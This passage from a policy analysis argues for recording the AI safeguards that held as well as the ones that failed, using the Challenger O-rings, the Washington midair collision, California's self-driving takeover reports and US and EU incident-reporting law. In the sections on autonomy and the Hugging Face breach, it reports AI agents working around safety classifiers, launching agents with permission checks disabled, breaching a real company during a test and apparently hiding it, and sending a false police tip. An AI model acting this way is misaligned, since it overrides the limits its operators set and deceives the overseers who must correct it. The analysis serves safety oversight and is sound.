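Field records could improve several inputs that the paper leaves to expert judgment. A developer's records of banned accounts would show roughly how many people make serious attempts, how long they persist and whether their requests resemble the experts' list. Researchers could also use these records to test the paper's assumption that red-team members are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. Persistence would be hard to measure, though, because someone who seems to give up may have switched to another company's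 model.

After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. In one simulation, attackers suddenly gain a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to answer almost any harmful request. The risk takes three months to cross the limit because the attacks take a long time, so a month's delay is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would not work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

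Frequent repairs make field records harder to use in this design. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, so no version would face attacks for more than a day. The developer would have to pool records across versions, which requires judgment.

### Releasing a model

A new model has no field record at release, so developers rely mainly on tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes which cyber requests the safeguards block and how internal and external testers tried to get around them. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That result is more reassuring if many people searched for a long time, just as a clean field record is more reassuring if it covers many demands.

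Field events affected Anthropic's risk assessment. The company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" after its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Those events were failures, and published release decisions that relied on records of successful defenses are harder to find.

Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, which had been in general use for about two months. If Anthropic had counted the real biology threats in that time and how many the classifier missed, it could have used that failure rate as a starting estimate for Fable 5.1. The refusal rate would be less useful for this estimate, because refusals come from the model, which had changed.

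Published case studies could not have filled the gap. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, but the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

### Widening access

Developers often give a powerful model to a small group first. Anthropic, for example, limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, to people and organizations it has vetted. Several months without a successful attack in such a group are weak evidence for widening access, because vetted users probably launch few attacks and so rarely test the safeguards. If a million requests included only three real attacks and the safeguards stopped all three, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be 63%. Those months may show that the vetting works, but they don't help developers decide whether the model is safe for people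 who haven't been vetted.

A developer can also widen access by loosening a filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. Anthropic also checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and sensitive research questions, but it published no failure rate for them.

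Records of earlier blocks would be especially valuable for this decision, because the developer can run them through the new filter before anyone uses it. Suppose the old filter blocked 100,000 requests and the new one would allow 85,000 of them. If reviewers read a random 300 of the newly allowed requests and find none that are dangerous, about 850 of the 85,000 could still be dangerous. To be confident that no more than ten were, they would have to read about 25,000, or fewer if they focused on the requests that looked most dangerous.

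This check covers only requests people made while the old filter was in place. Attackers who had given up on biology questions might try again once they heard the filter was more permissive.

### Adding autonomy and removing a safeguard

Giving an AI agent more autonomy usually means removing a check, such as human approval for each action. According to Anthropic's system card, internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs).

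That rate looks very low partly because the denominator includes all the routine work in which the model never met a restriction. In a million completions, 0.01% would be 100 cases. If the model met a relevant restriction only 1,000 times, it would have bypassed 10% of them. The number of times the model met a restriction and respected it would be far more informative for a decision about autonomy. Some workarounds may also have escaped notice. Anthropic found the model among the most capable it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

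Before removing human approval, a company should find out which harmful actions only the reviewers catch. It could take 300 harmful actions that the reviewers rejected and run them through the remaining safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 270, the reviewers were the only protection against the other 30, and the company could judge whether that risk was acceptable. It could not learn this from the total number of rejections, since the other safeguards might have caught all of them or none.

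A safeguard that has stopped nothing for a year is not necessarily redundant either. It may come last in the sequence, like the relief valve, and have had nothing to stop. In the earlier example of shared causes, removing the third similar safeguard raised the joint failure rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but removing the second as well would raise it to 1%, so the small effect of removing one does not justify removing both.

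### Rolling back

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that little evidence can be enough to withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement that restored access on July 1 as a fragile truce.

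The decision did not depend on a failure rate. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic does not say how many trials the 99% figure is based on, and the figure covers only the reported technique, not others that attackers might try.

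Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they unlock, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Field records would help most with the last two, because logs could show how many attempts a jailbreak usually takes and whether unrelated accounts have started using it.

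Counts can also give early warning that a safeguard is getting worse. Suppose a filter normally fails on 1% of attacks and the developer detects a fifth of the failures, so it expects to find two per 1,000 attacks. The developer could decide in advance to investigate whenever it finds six or more in a batch of 1,000. Fewer than 2% of batches would cause a false alarm. If the true failure rate rose to 5%, a batch would trigger an investigation about 93% of the time, assuming that the attacks were independent and the detection rate hadn't changed.

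A rule like this suits fraud or spam, where the developer can tolerate a few more failures before it acts. Where one successful attack could cause a disaster, waiting for a sixth failure would be reckless. The developer should restrict access as soon as it confirms a single serious bypass, then use its logs to find out how long the weakness had existed and who else had used it.

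## How records of success can mislead

A developer can count its filter's successes accurately and still make worse decisions because of the count. Managers may relax after reading about threats that did no harm, or they may file the reports without changing anything. If a permit or a bonus depends on the count, staff also have a reason to raise the count rather than improve the safeguard.

### Escapes that feel like successes

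Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge near misses, which they define more narrowly than most reporting schemes do, as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one experiment, participants rated a manager whose decisions about a space mission were always the same but led to success, a near miss or failure. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors all rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly higher in both cases than after a failure.

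In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect people's later decisions. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a storm threatened its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but one group didn't get a final paragraph about near misses. The participants who read that paragraph felt less at risk and more often chose to drive on.

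A rover's safe crossing gives people little reason to think storms are less dangerous than the data suggest. If a storm damages the wheels one time in four, a rover should still come through unharmed three times out of four. Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) relays Dillon's summary that people tell themselves "It worked, so let's do it again."

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deepwater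 oil drilling, and among people with differing experience of the hazard.

A safety record can present the same event as a success or as a warning. Lean Blog's *Outcome Bias, Near Misses, and Two Vials of Vecuronium* retells an anonymous and unverified story about a nurse who reached for an antibiotic and picked up a drug that paralyzes muscles, which had been stored among eight or ten similar bottles of the antibiotic. She noticed before it reached the patient, but 20 years later she still could not explain what had made her stop. A hospital could record that "the nurse's check held", or that a lethal drug was on the wrong shelf and only an unexplained hesitation kept it from a patient. Both entries would be accurate, but only the second would give a manager a reason to rearrange the shelf.

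We think these experiments are good evidence that the wording of a record matters. However, they measured choices in scenarios and games, and the results may not carry over to a safety team that discusses an event for a week. They also concern escapes that depended on chance. If a filter stops 3,000 real attacks because it works as designed, its owner should trust it more.

### The shuttle's O-rings

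A well-known case of false reassurance is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to seal that joint. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded a ring, but the boosters had worked and the crews had returned safely. Engineers and managers gradually began to treat some erosion as acceptable, although the design allowed for none.

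On one flight, the erosion went about a third as deep as it had to go for a ring to fail in tests, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected that reasoning. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The beam was never supposed to crack, so the engineers no longer understand how it behaves.

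The flights on which nothing went wrong were also important. On the night before the launch, engineers who were worried about the cold discussed earlier flights with O-ring damage. Those flights had taken place at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage or leaking gas |
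|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Challenger launched on a far colder morning than any earlier shuttle flight. People usually cite its O-ring failure as a warning against trusting past success, but it also shows why success should be recorded. Managers were wrong to take comfort from flights that returned with damaged O-rings, and they could have learned a lot from the flights whose rings were intact.

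### Recording the margin

Recording how much protection was left when a threat stopped is a natural way to avoid false reassurance. European aviation already does this by scoring the barriers that remained. An AI incident record could do something similar for a single filter by noting how far a blocked answer was above the filter's threshold. Suppose a filter blocks any answer with a risk score of 0.90 or more. Answers scoring 0.91 and 0.99 would both count as "stopped", but a slight change of wording might have got the first one through.

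The O-ring case suggests adding to this rule that the margin should be measured against what each safeguard was designed to do. If staff see only that an output filter caught an answer, and not that the model should have refused the request, they may come to treat relying on the filter as normal.

The framing experiments suggest that a margin field would make readers more careful, but nobody seems to have tested whether such a field on a real incident form leads to safer decisions. Researchers could test this with fairly few resources by giving two groups of safety staff the same set of blocked attacks, showing only one group the margins, and comparing which safeguards each group chooses to strengthen.

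### 15,214 close encounters

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was about to land, and the helicopter was following a published route that passed below the approach to the runway.

Government data systems already held years of evidence that aircraft were passing too close to each other there. Michigan Public (2025) reports figures that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, released that March. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial airplanes and helicopters, about one for every 62 of the airport's 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

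Other sources gave very different totals. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony by the board's chair, includes these averages:

| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's automated risk system | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | Aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 |
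| Radar data for the same routes | Aircraft within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Automatic instructions to pilots to climb or descend | 15 |
| Voluntary and mandatory reports | Close calls that people reported | More than 1 |

The official count works out to 390 a month, so it apparently used the first definition. Price (2026), head of the investigation's safety data group, notes in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. An official checking whether the airport was becoming more dangerous would have had to choose a definition first.

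The FAA's automated system also flagged individual events for review, producing 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the collision. According to Homendy, reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that time. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and one manager acknowledged that different reviewers might judge the same collision risk differently.

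Some organizations had even less information. The airline that operated the jet could not see the FAA's radar and proximity data. The Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and no reports of near collisions in the area, even though, as Price found, 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limit at least once.

The safeguard that failed that night had a long record of apparent success. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for avoiding an airplane once they reported seeing it. This nearly always worked, and Homendy said that made it harder for a busy controller to notice when it didn't. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported seeing the other aircraft before he had, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the accident flight probably had the same habit. A log of pilots reporting "traffic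 in sight" would therefore have included some occasions when the safeguard was not operating. In her testimony, Homendy connected this drift to "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger.

### Eleven years of proposals

Some people did use the records. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground.

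A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude along the river's eastern shore could pass about 75 feet below an airplane on that approach. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed that section of the route from its charts about six weeks later. It could have acted years earlier. FlightGlobal quotes Homendy as saying the FAA could have used the data "any time".

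The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because more than 15,000 close encounters had passed without a crash. But the controllers had identified the right place and suggested a remedy before the collision. A better database might have strengthened their case, but it would not have required anyone to respond to them.

### An owner, a deadline and a check

The usual advice is to give every important report an owner and a deadline. Wu (2011), in *Near Miss with Bedside Medications*, gives the example of an emergency department patient who took home a syringe of a powerful heart drug that staff had left by his bed. He tried to inject it the next day, but the syringe had no needle and the drug squirted over his stomach. The hospital's safety committee assigned three tasks: one committee would add a stop time to orders for bedside drugs, the head of emergency nursing would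 have a nurse supervise the packing of all medicines, and the pharmacy would add warning labels. Wu suggests an audit after six months to check whether the changes happened.

This is sensible advice, but Wu offers no evidence that it prevents errors, and the Washington case shows how it can fail. FAA rules named the directors responsible for reviewing helicopter charts and required a review every year. Homendy reports that the agency could not produce documents showing that anyone had carried out those reviews for the Washington chart. Besides an owner and a deadline, there therefore needs to be someone outside the owner's office who notices when the deadline passes.

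The evidence for sending records to the people who can act on them is slightly better. When an airliner's pilots get an automatic warning to avoid a helicopter, the helicopter's crew may never find out. One operator in the area changed its procedures, without being made to, after learning that its helicopters had set off such warnings. This is only one example, and it is unclear from the testimony whether the number of warnings fell.

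The NTSB addresses its recommendations to named recipients and publicly judges their replies. It issued 50 recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. In one, it asked for a standard definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters. In another, it asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in an event while the data still exist. The board found a third of the FAA's replies unacceptable, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported in August that aircraft were still getting too close together despite some changes.

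Congress has moved slowly too. Negotiators from four committees announced a final agreement on a safety bill nearly two years after the collision (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Its main requirement is that aircraft in crowded airspace have systems that help pilots locate other aircraft nearby, except on high-security missions (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). So public scrutiny makes inaction easier to see without guaranteeing a quick response.

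An AI developer could not assign an owner to each of 15,000 blocked attacks, and it should not try, because too many alerts can make people less responsive. Homendy cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are nuisance alerts, and warns that these may dull controllers' responses to the critical ones. The developer could instead group its records by weakness. If several requests get past a model's refusals in the same way before a filter stops them, one named person should have perhaps 30 days to propose a repair or explain in writing why none is needed. A written explanation lets other people challenge the reasons, which the Washington controllers could not do because they never received them.

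### Scoring cars by human takeovers

When a test driver grabs the wheel because a self-driving car is about to make a mistake, the intervention is a successful defense. California collected reports of these takeovers, called disengagements, for years. According to the legal definition in California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement occurred when the car detected a failure in its self-driving technology, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car without a driver, it occurred when safety required somebody to deactivate the technology.

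Companies reported their disengagements each year along with the miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode. Dividing the miles by the disengagements produces a simple score, and it is tempting to rank companies by it. But the score depends heavily on where the cars drive. In this invented example, each company drives 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet roads | 10,000 miles, 1 takeover | 90,000 miles, 18 takeovers |
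| Busy streets | 90,000 miles, 90 takeovers | 10,000 miles, 20 takeovers |
| Miles per takeover, all roads | About 1,100 | About 2,600 |

Company B has the better overall score because it does most of its driving on the easier kind of road, even though it needs twice as many takeovers per mile as Company A on both kinds.

Drivers' habits also affect the score. A cautious driver might take over whenever a cyclist comes near, while another might wait to see what the car does. Companies logged more than nine million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, but nearly half of those miles were driverless, so no test driver was there to take over. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

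A company could improve its score by fixing its software, but also by adding miles on easy roads, classifying more takeovers as routine, or encouraging drivers to wait longer before intervening. Encouraging drivers to wait would be dangerous because it would weaken the safeguard to improve the score. These incentives follow from how the score works, and they do not show that any company acted on them.

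California ended disengagement reports in rules it finalized on April 28, 2026, but for a different reason. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and no longer seemed the most meaningful measure of safety. The industry had made the same argument and opposed any expansion of the reports.

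### What California counts now

Companies now file several monthly reports instead of one yearly summary:

| Report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the car from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a person driving or retrieving it |
| Hard braking | A test car slows sharply on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour |
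| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode under each permit |

The new categories are clearer than the old one, and the monthly mileage gives readers a rough idea of exposure. The hard-braking report also includes a measure of margin, because a company has to report the distance to the object that triggered the braking and how fast the car was closing on it. If the object was 15 meters away and the car was closing at 10 meters per second, the car had 1.5 seconds left. At 60 meters it would have had six. Readers could use this to tell a narrow escape from an early, cautious stop.

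But the narrower definition may exclude some of the most informative cases. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". Suppose the software is working normally but misjudges one cyclist, and the driver swerves in time. That would have been a disengagement under the old definition, because safety required the driver to act. Under the new one, a company could plausibly argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The department can ask for more information about a failure, but that may not help with events it doesn't know about.

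The companies also still decide what to report. Police officers can now issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, but the manufacturer is responsible for passing that notice to the department.

California has already had trouble with selective evidence. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. A record that ended at the first stop would have made the car's response look successful. According to the California Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

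### Gaming a count of successful defenses

A count of attacks blocked by an AI filter would be at least as easy to manipulate as a count of takeovers. Suppose a filter stops 95 of 100 serious attacks, a failure rate of 5%. If the developer also counts 900 crude requests that the filter always catches, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though the filter is no better at stopping serious attacks. The developer could also make the filter more sensitive and count the extra false alarms as defenses.

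Two rules would help. For each type of threat, developers should report the number of demands (times a defense was needed) alongside the number of successes, and outside auditors should check random samples of the blocked and allowed messages. If a fifth of the claimed defenses were really false alarms, an auditor who read 30 at random would be almost certain to find at least one. The auditors must draw the sample themselves from the complete log, because a company that chooses the examples can leave out its failures.

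The benefit of reporting demands by type follows mostly from arithmetic. In the invented car example, anyone who saw the separate figures for quiet and busy roads would rank the two companies correctly. We are less sure how much audits would help. They should catch crude exaggeration but may not catch a company that leaves events out of its log. California's new reports do not settle the question, because they are only months old and rely on companies to identify the reportable events.

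Leaving successes out of the record would not remove the problem, because people can distort failure counts too. The FAA's reviewers counted none of 874 automatic warnings as near midair collisions, and nobody needed to falsify anything. Legal protection for reporters can reduce the pressure to hide failures. A company can reduce the pressure to inflate successes by not tying staff bonuses to the count.

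## Reporting duties and what regulators could do with the data

No AI incident-reporting law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to report which safeguards worked. These laws also leave out most near misses, so regulators tend to learn about an event only when safeguards failed to prevent harm.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to tell national authorities about any "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify. Providers usually have 15 days to report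 after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure.

The Act's original timetable started the high-risk rules in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, until December 2027 at the latest. The other duty clearly applies already, and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

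A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out what these reports should contain. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. It also calls for a root-cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, plus any data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. These items cover about half of a good safeguard record, since the code has no matching item for safeguards that worked. The reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025 is for serious incidents, so nobody would fill it in for an attack that a filter stopped.

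California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
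- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no harm, so it covers a narrow class of near misses. It might cover a deception that a monitor caught in time. But the report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could describe the incident without mentioning the monitor.

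The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and four items, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers that fail to report will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes preparations in November, when the state also opened registration for large developers.

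New York may be able to improve its form without a new law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can adopt rules as needed, while California's law gives its agency no such broad power. The four items are the minimum that New York's reporting system must include, so the regulator could probably add a question about safeguards.

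In both states, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company with slow monitoring can therefore report on time months after the event. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. That tip would fall well below either state's reporting threshold, but a serious incident could go unnoticed for just as long. If the form included the time from event to detection, regulators could see how well the monitoring had worked.

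### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible and had been taking part in an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI arguably did not have to report the breach to California. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply, and an incident must meet every part of that category's definition.

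It was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but an outside report in late August found signs that they had. The exception for tests may not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach was far from killing 50 people.

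Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10, before the outside report had come out, that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena object in general to applying a threshold before there is a report. A developer often can't know whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody has investigated, they argue, and reports are supposed to supply that information.

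OpenAI notified the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. EU law may not have required the notification, but the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better than anything on California's list. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

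Even if California had required a report, its four items could have left out nearly everything about the safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its released products, so their status would be "absent, known". The test environment failed to contain the agents. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the breach, which may be the closest thing to a successful defense in the event. But SB 53 requires the model's developer to report, and Hugging Face was the target. It could have filed a report only as a member of the public, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

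OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The new federal process

The US government began building its own reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Hoefer writes that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

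The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if this affects nobody outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both seem to fit. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it. That definition is much broader than California's deception category and would include both an agent that a monitor stopped just in time and one that failed by luck.

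It would exclude many other successful defenses. If an outsider directs the agent's action, for example through a prompt injection, the agencies do not treat the event as primarily a control incident. Stopping a criminal from obtaining ransomware with a filter would therefore not count as a control near miss. The task force's own process is supposed to cover jailbreaks and hacks, so it might collect those cases, depending on how Michael designs it.

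The agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and write after-action reports. An investigator with all these logs, analyses and reports could complete most of a safeguard record, but developers can decline to follow the practices.

### Two cybersecurity rules that go further

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential and important services, defines a near miss in a way that AI regulators could borrow almost unchanged. The definition covers an event that could have compromised data or services but that "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". It therefore includes both events stopped by a defense and events avoided by luck, and it distinguishes between them. Companies must report significant incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. They can choose whether to report near misses, and doing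 so cannot create new obligations for them. Every three months, national authorities send the EU's cybersecurity agency anonymized totals that include the reported near misses.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers safeguards more fully. Companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and must describe, where applicable, the weaknesses that attackers exploited and "the security defenses that were in place". The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. Even then, companies won't have to report an attack that their defenses stopped completely, because it isn't a substantial incident, and they can list their defenses without explaining which ones slowed the attacker.

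| Rule | Does it cover near misses? | What must reports include about safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Nothing specified in the Act itself |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Only data connected to a serious incident | Those that failed or that someone got around |
| California SB 53 | Only some cases of deception | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only some cases of deception | Nothing |
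| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes, voluntarily | Root-cause analysis, also voluntary |
| NIS2 | Yes, voluntarily | Measures taken to limit the incident |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | No | Defenses in place, but not whether each one held |

An AI law could use NIS2's definition to decide which events count and CIRCIA's question to find out about the defenses. The law would then only need to require a status for each defense, as in the record format described earlier.

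### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
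6. Try out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the Hugging Face breach much more likely to be reportable. The seventh addresses the problem at Washington's airport, where people had the records but nobody had to respond to them. None of the seven is specifically about recording safeguards that held, but mandatory near-miss reports would bring in many more cases where one did, and better-preserved data would help investigators identify the safeguard responsible.

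Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Many also collect reports from several groups of people, because no one group sees everything. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different aviation workers. In its data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

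Information about AI safeguards is at least as scattered. A developer can see its model's refusals, a customer may run its own filter, and only the target of an attack may know that its security software blocked an agent. In the visa case, the evidence was likewise split between Anthropic and the State Department.

Wei and Heim also sort reporting systems by seven design choices. Because systems rarely manage both learning and accountability, it makes sense to have two channels. Here is one way to apply the seven choices to AI safeguards:

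| Design choice | Mandatory channel | Voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to a regulator | Developers, employees, customers and targets, to a body that cannot fine them |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety, security and rights |
| How far the risk got | Serious harm and the most serious near misses | Other near misses and successful defenses |
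| Enforcement | Penalties for failing to report | None |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the regulator | Confidential |
| What happens next | Investigation and required repairs | Shared lessons |

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favors a mixed system. But a voluntary channel cannot produce reliable failure rates, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Reporting counts of demands and failures would have to be mandatory for the largest developers.

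### The burden of reporting

Reporting takes time that a developer may need for handling the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fast report would interfere, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over. They would let companies report many less urgent events periodically.

California and New York already require large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could attach a table of demands and failures for each main safeguard. If a developer also wrote 200 full records a quarter at half an hour each, and spent 50 hours a month reviewing a sample of blocked requests, the work would take 250 hours a quarter, or about half of one employee's time. Setting up the logs and searching for missed attacks would cost more, but the states' requirements apply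 to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The regulator's workload may be the bigger problem. Five such developers would send it 1,000 full records a quarter, and it gains nothing from records it doesn't read. A regulator with three analysts should set a higher threshold than one with 30.

A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a company that has to report whatever its risk assessments find but can decide how thorough they are. The same would apply to near misses, since a developer that never checks what its filter let through has no failures to report. Any reporting duty should therefore also require a minimum amount of checking.

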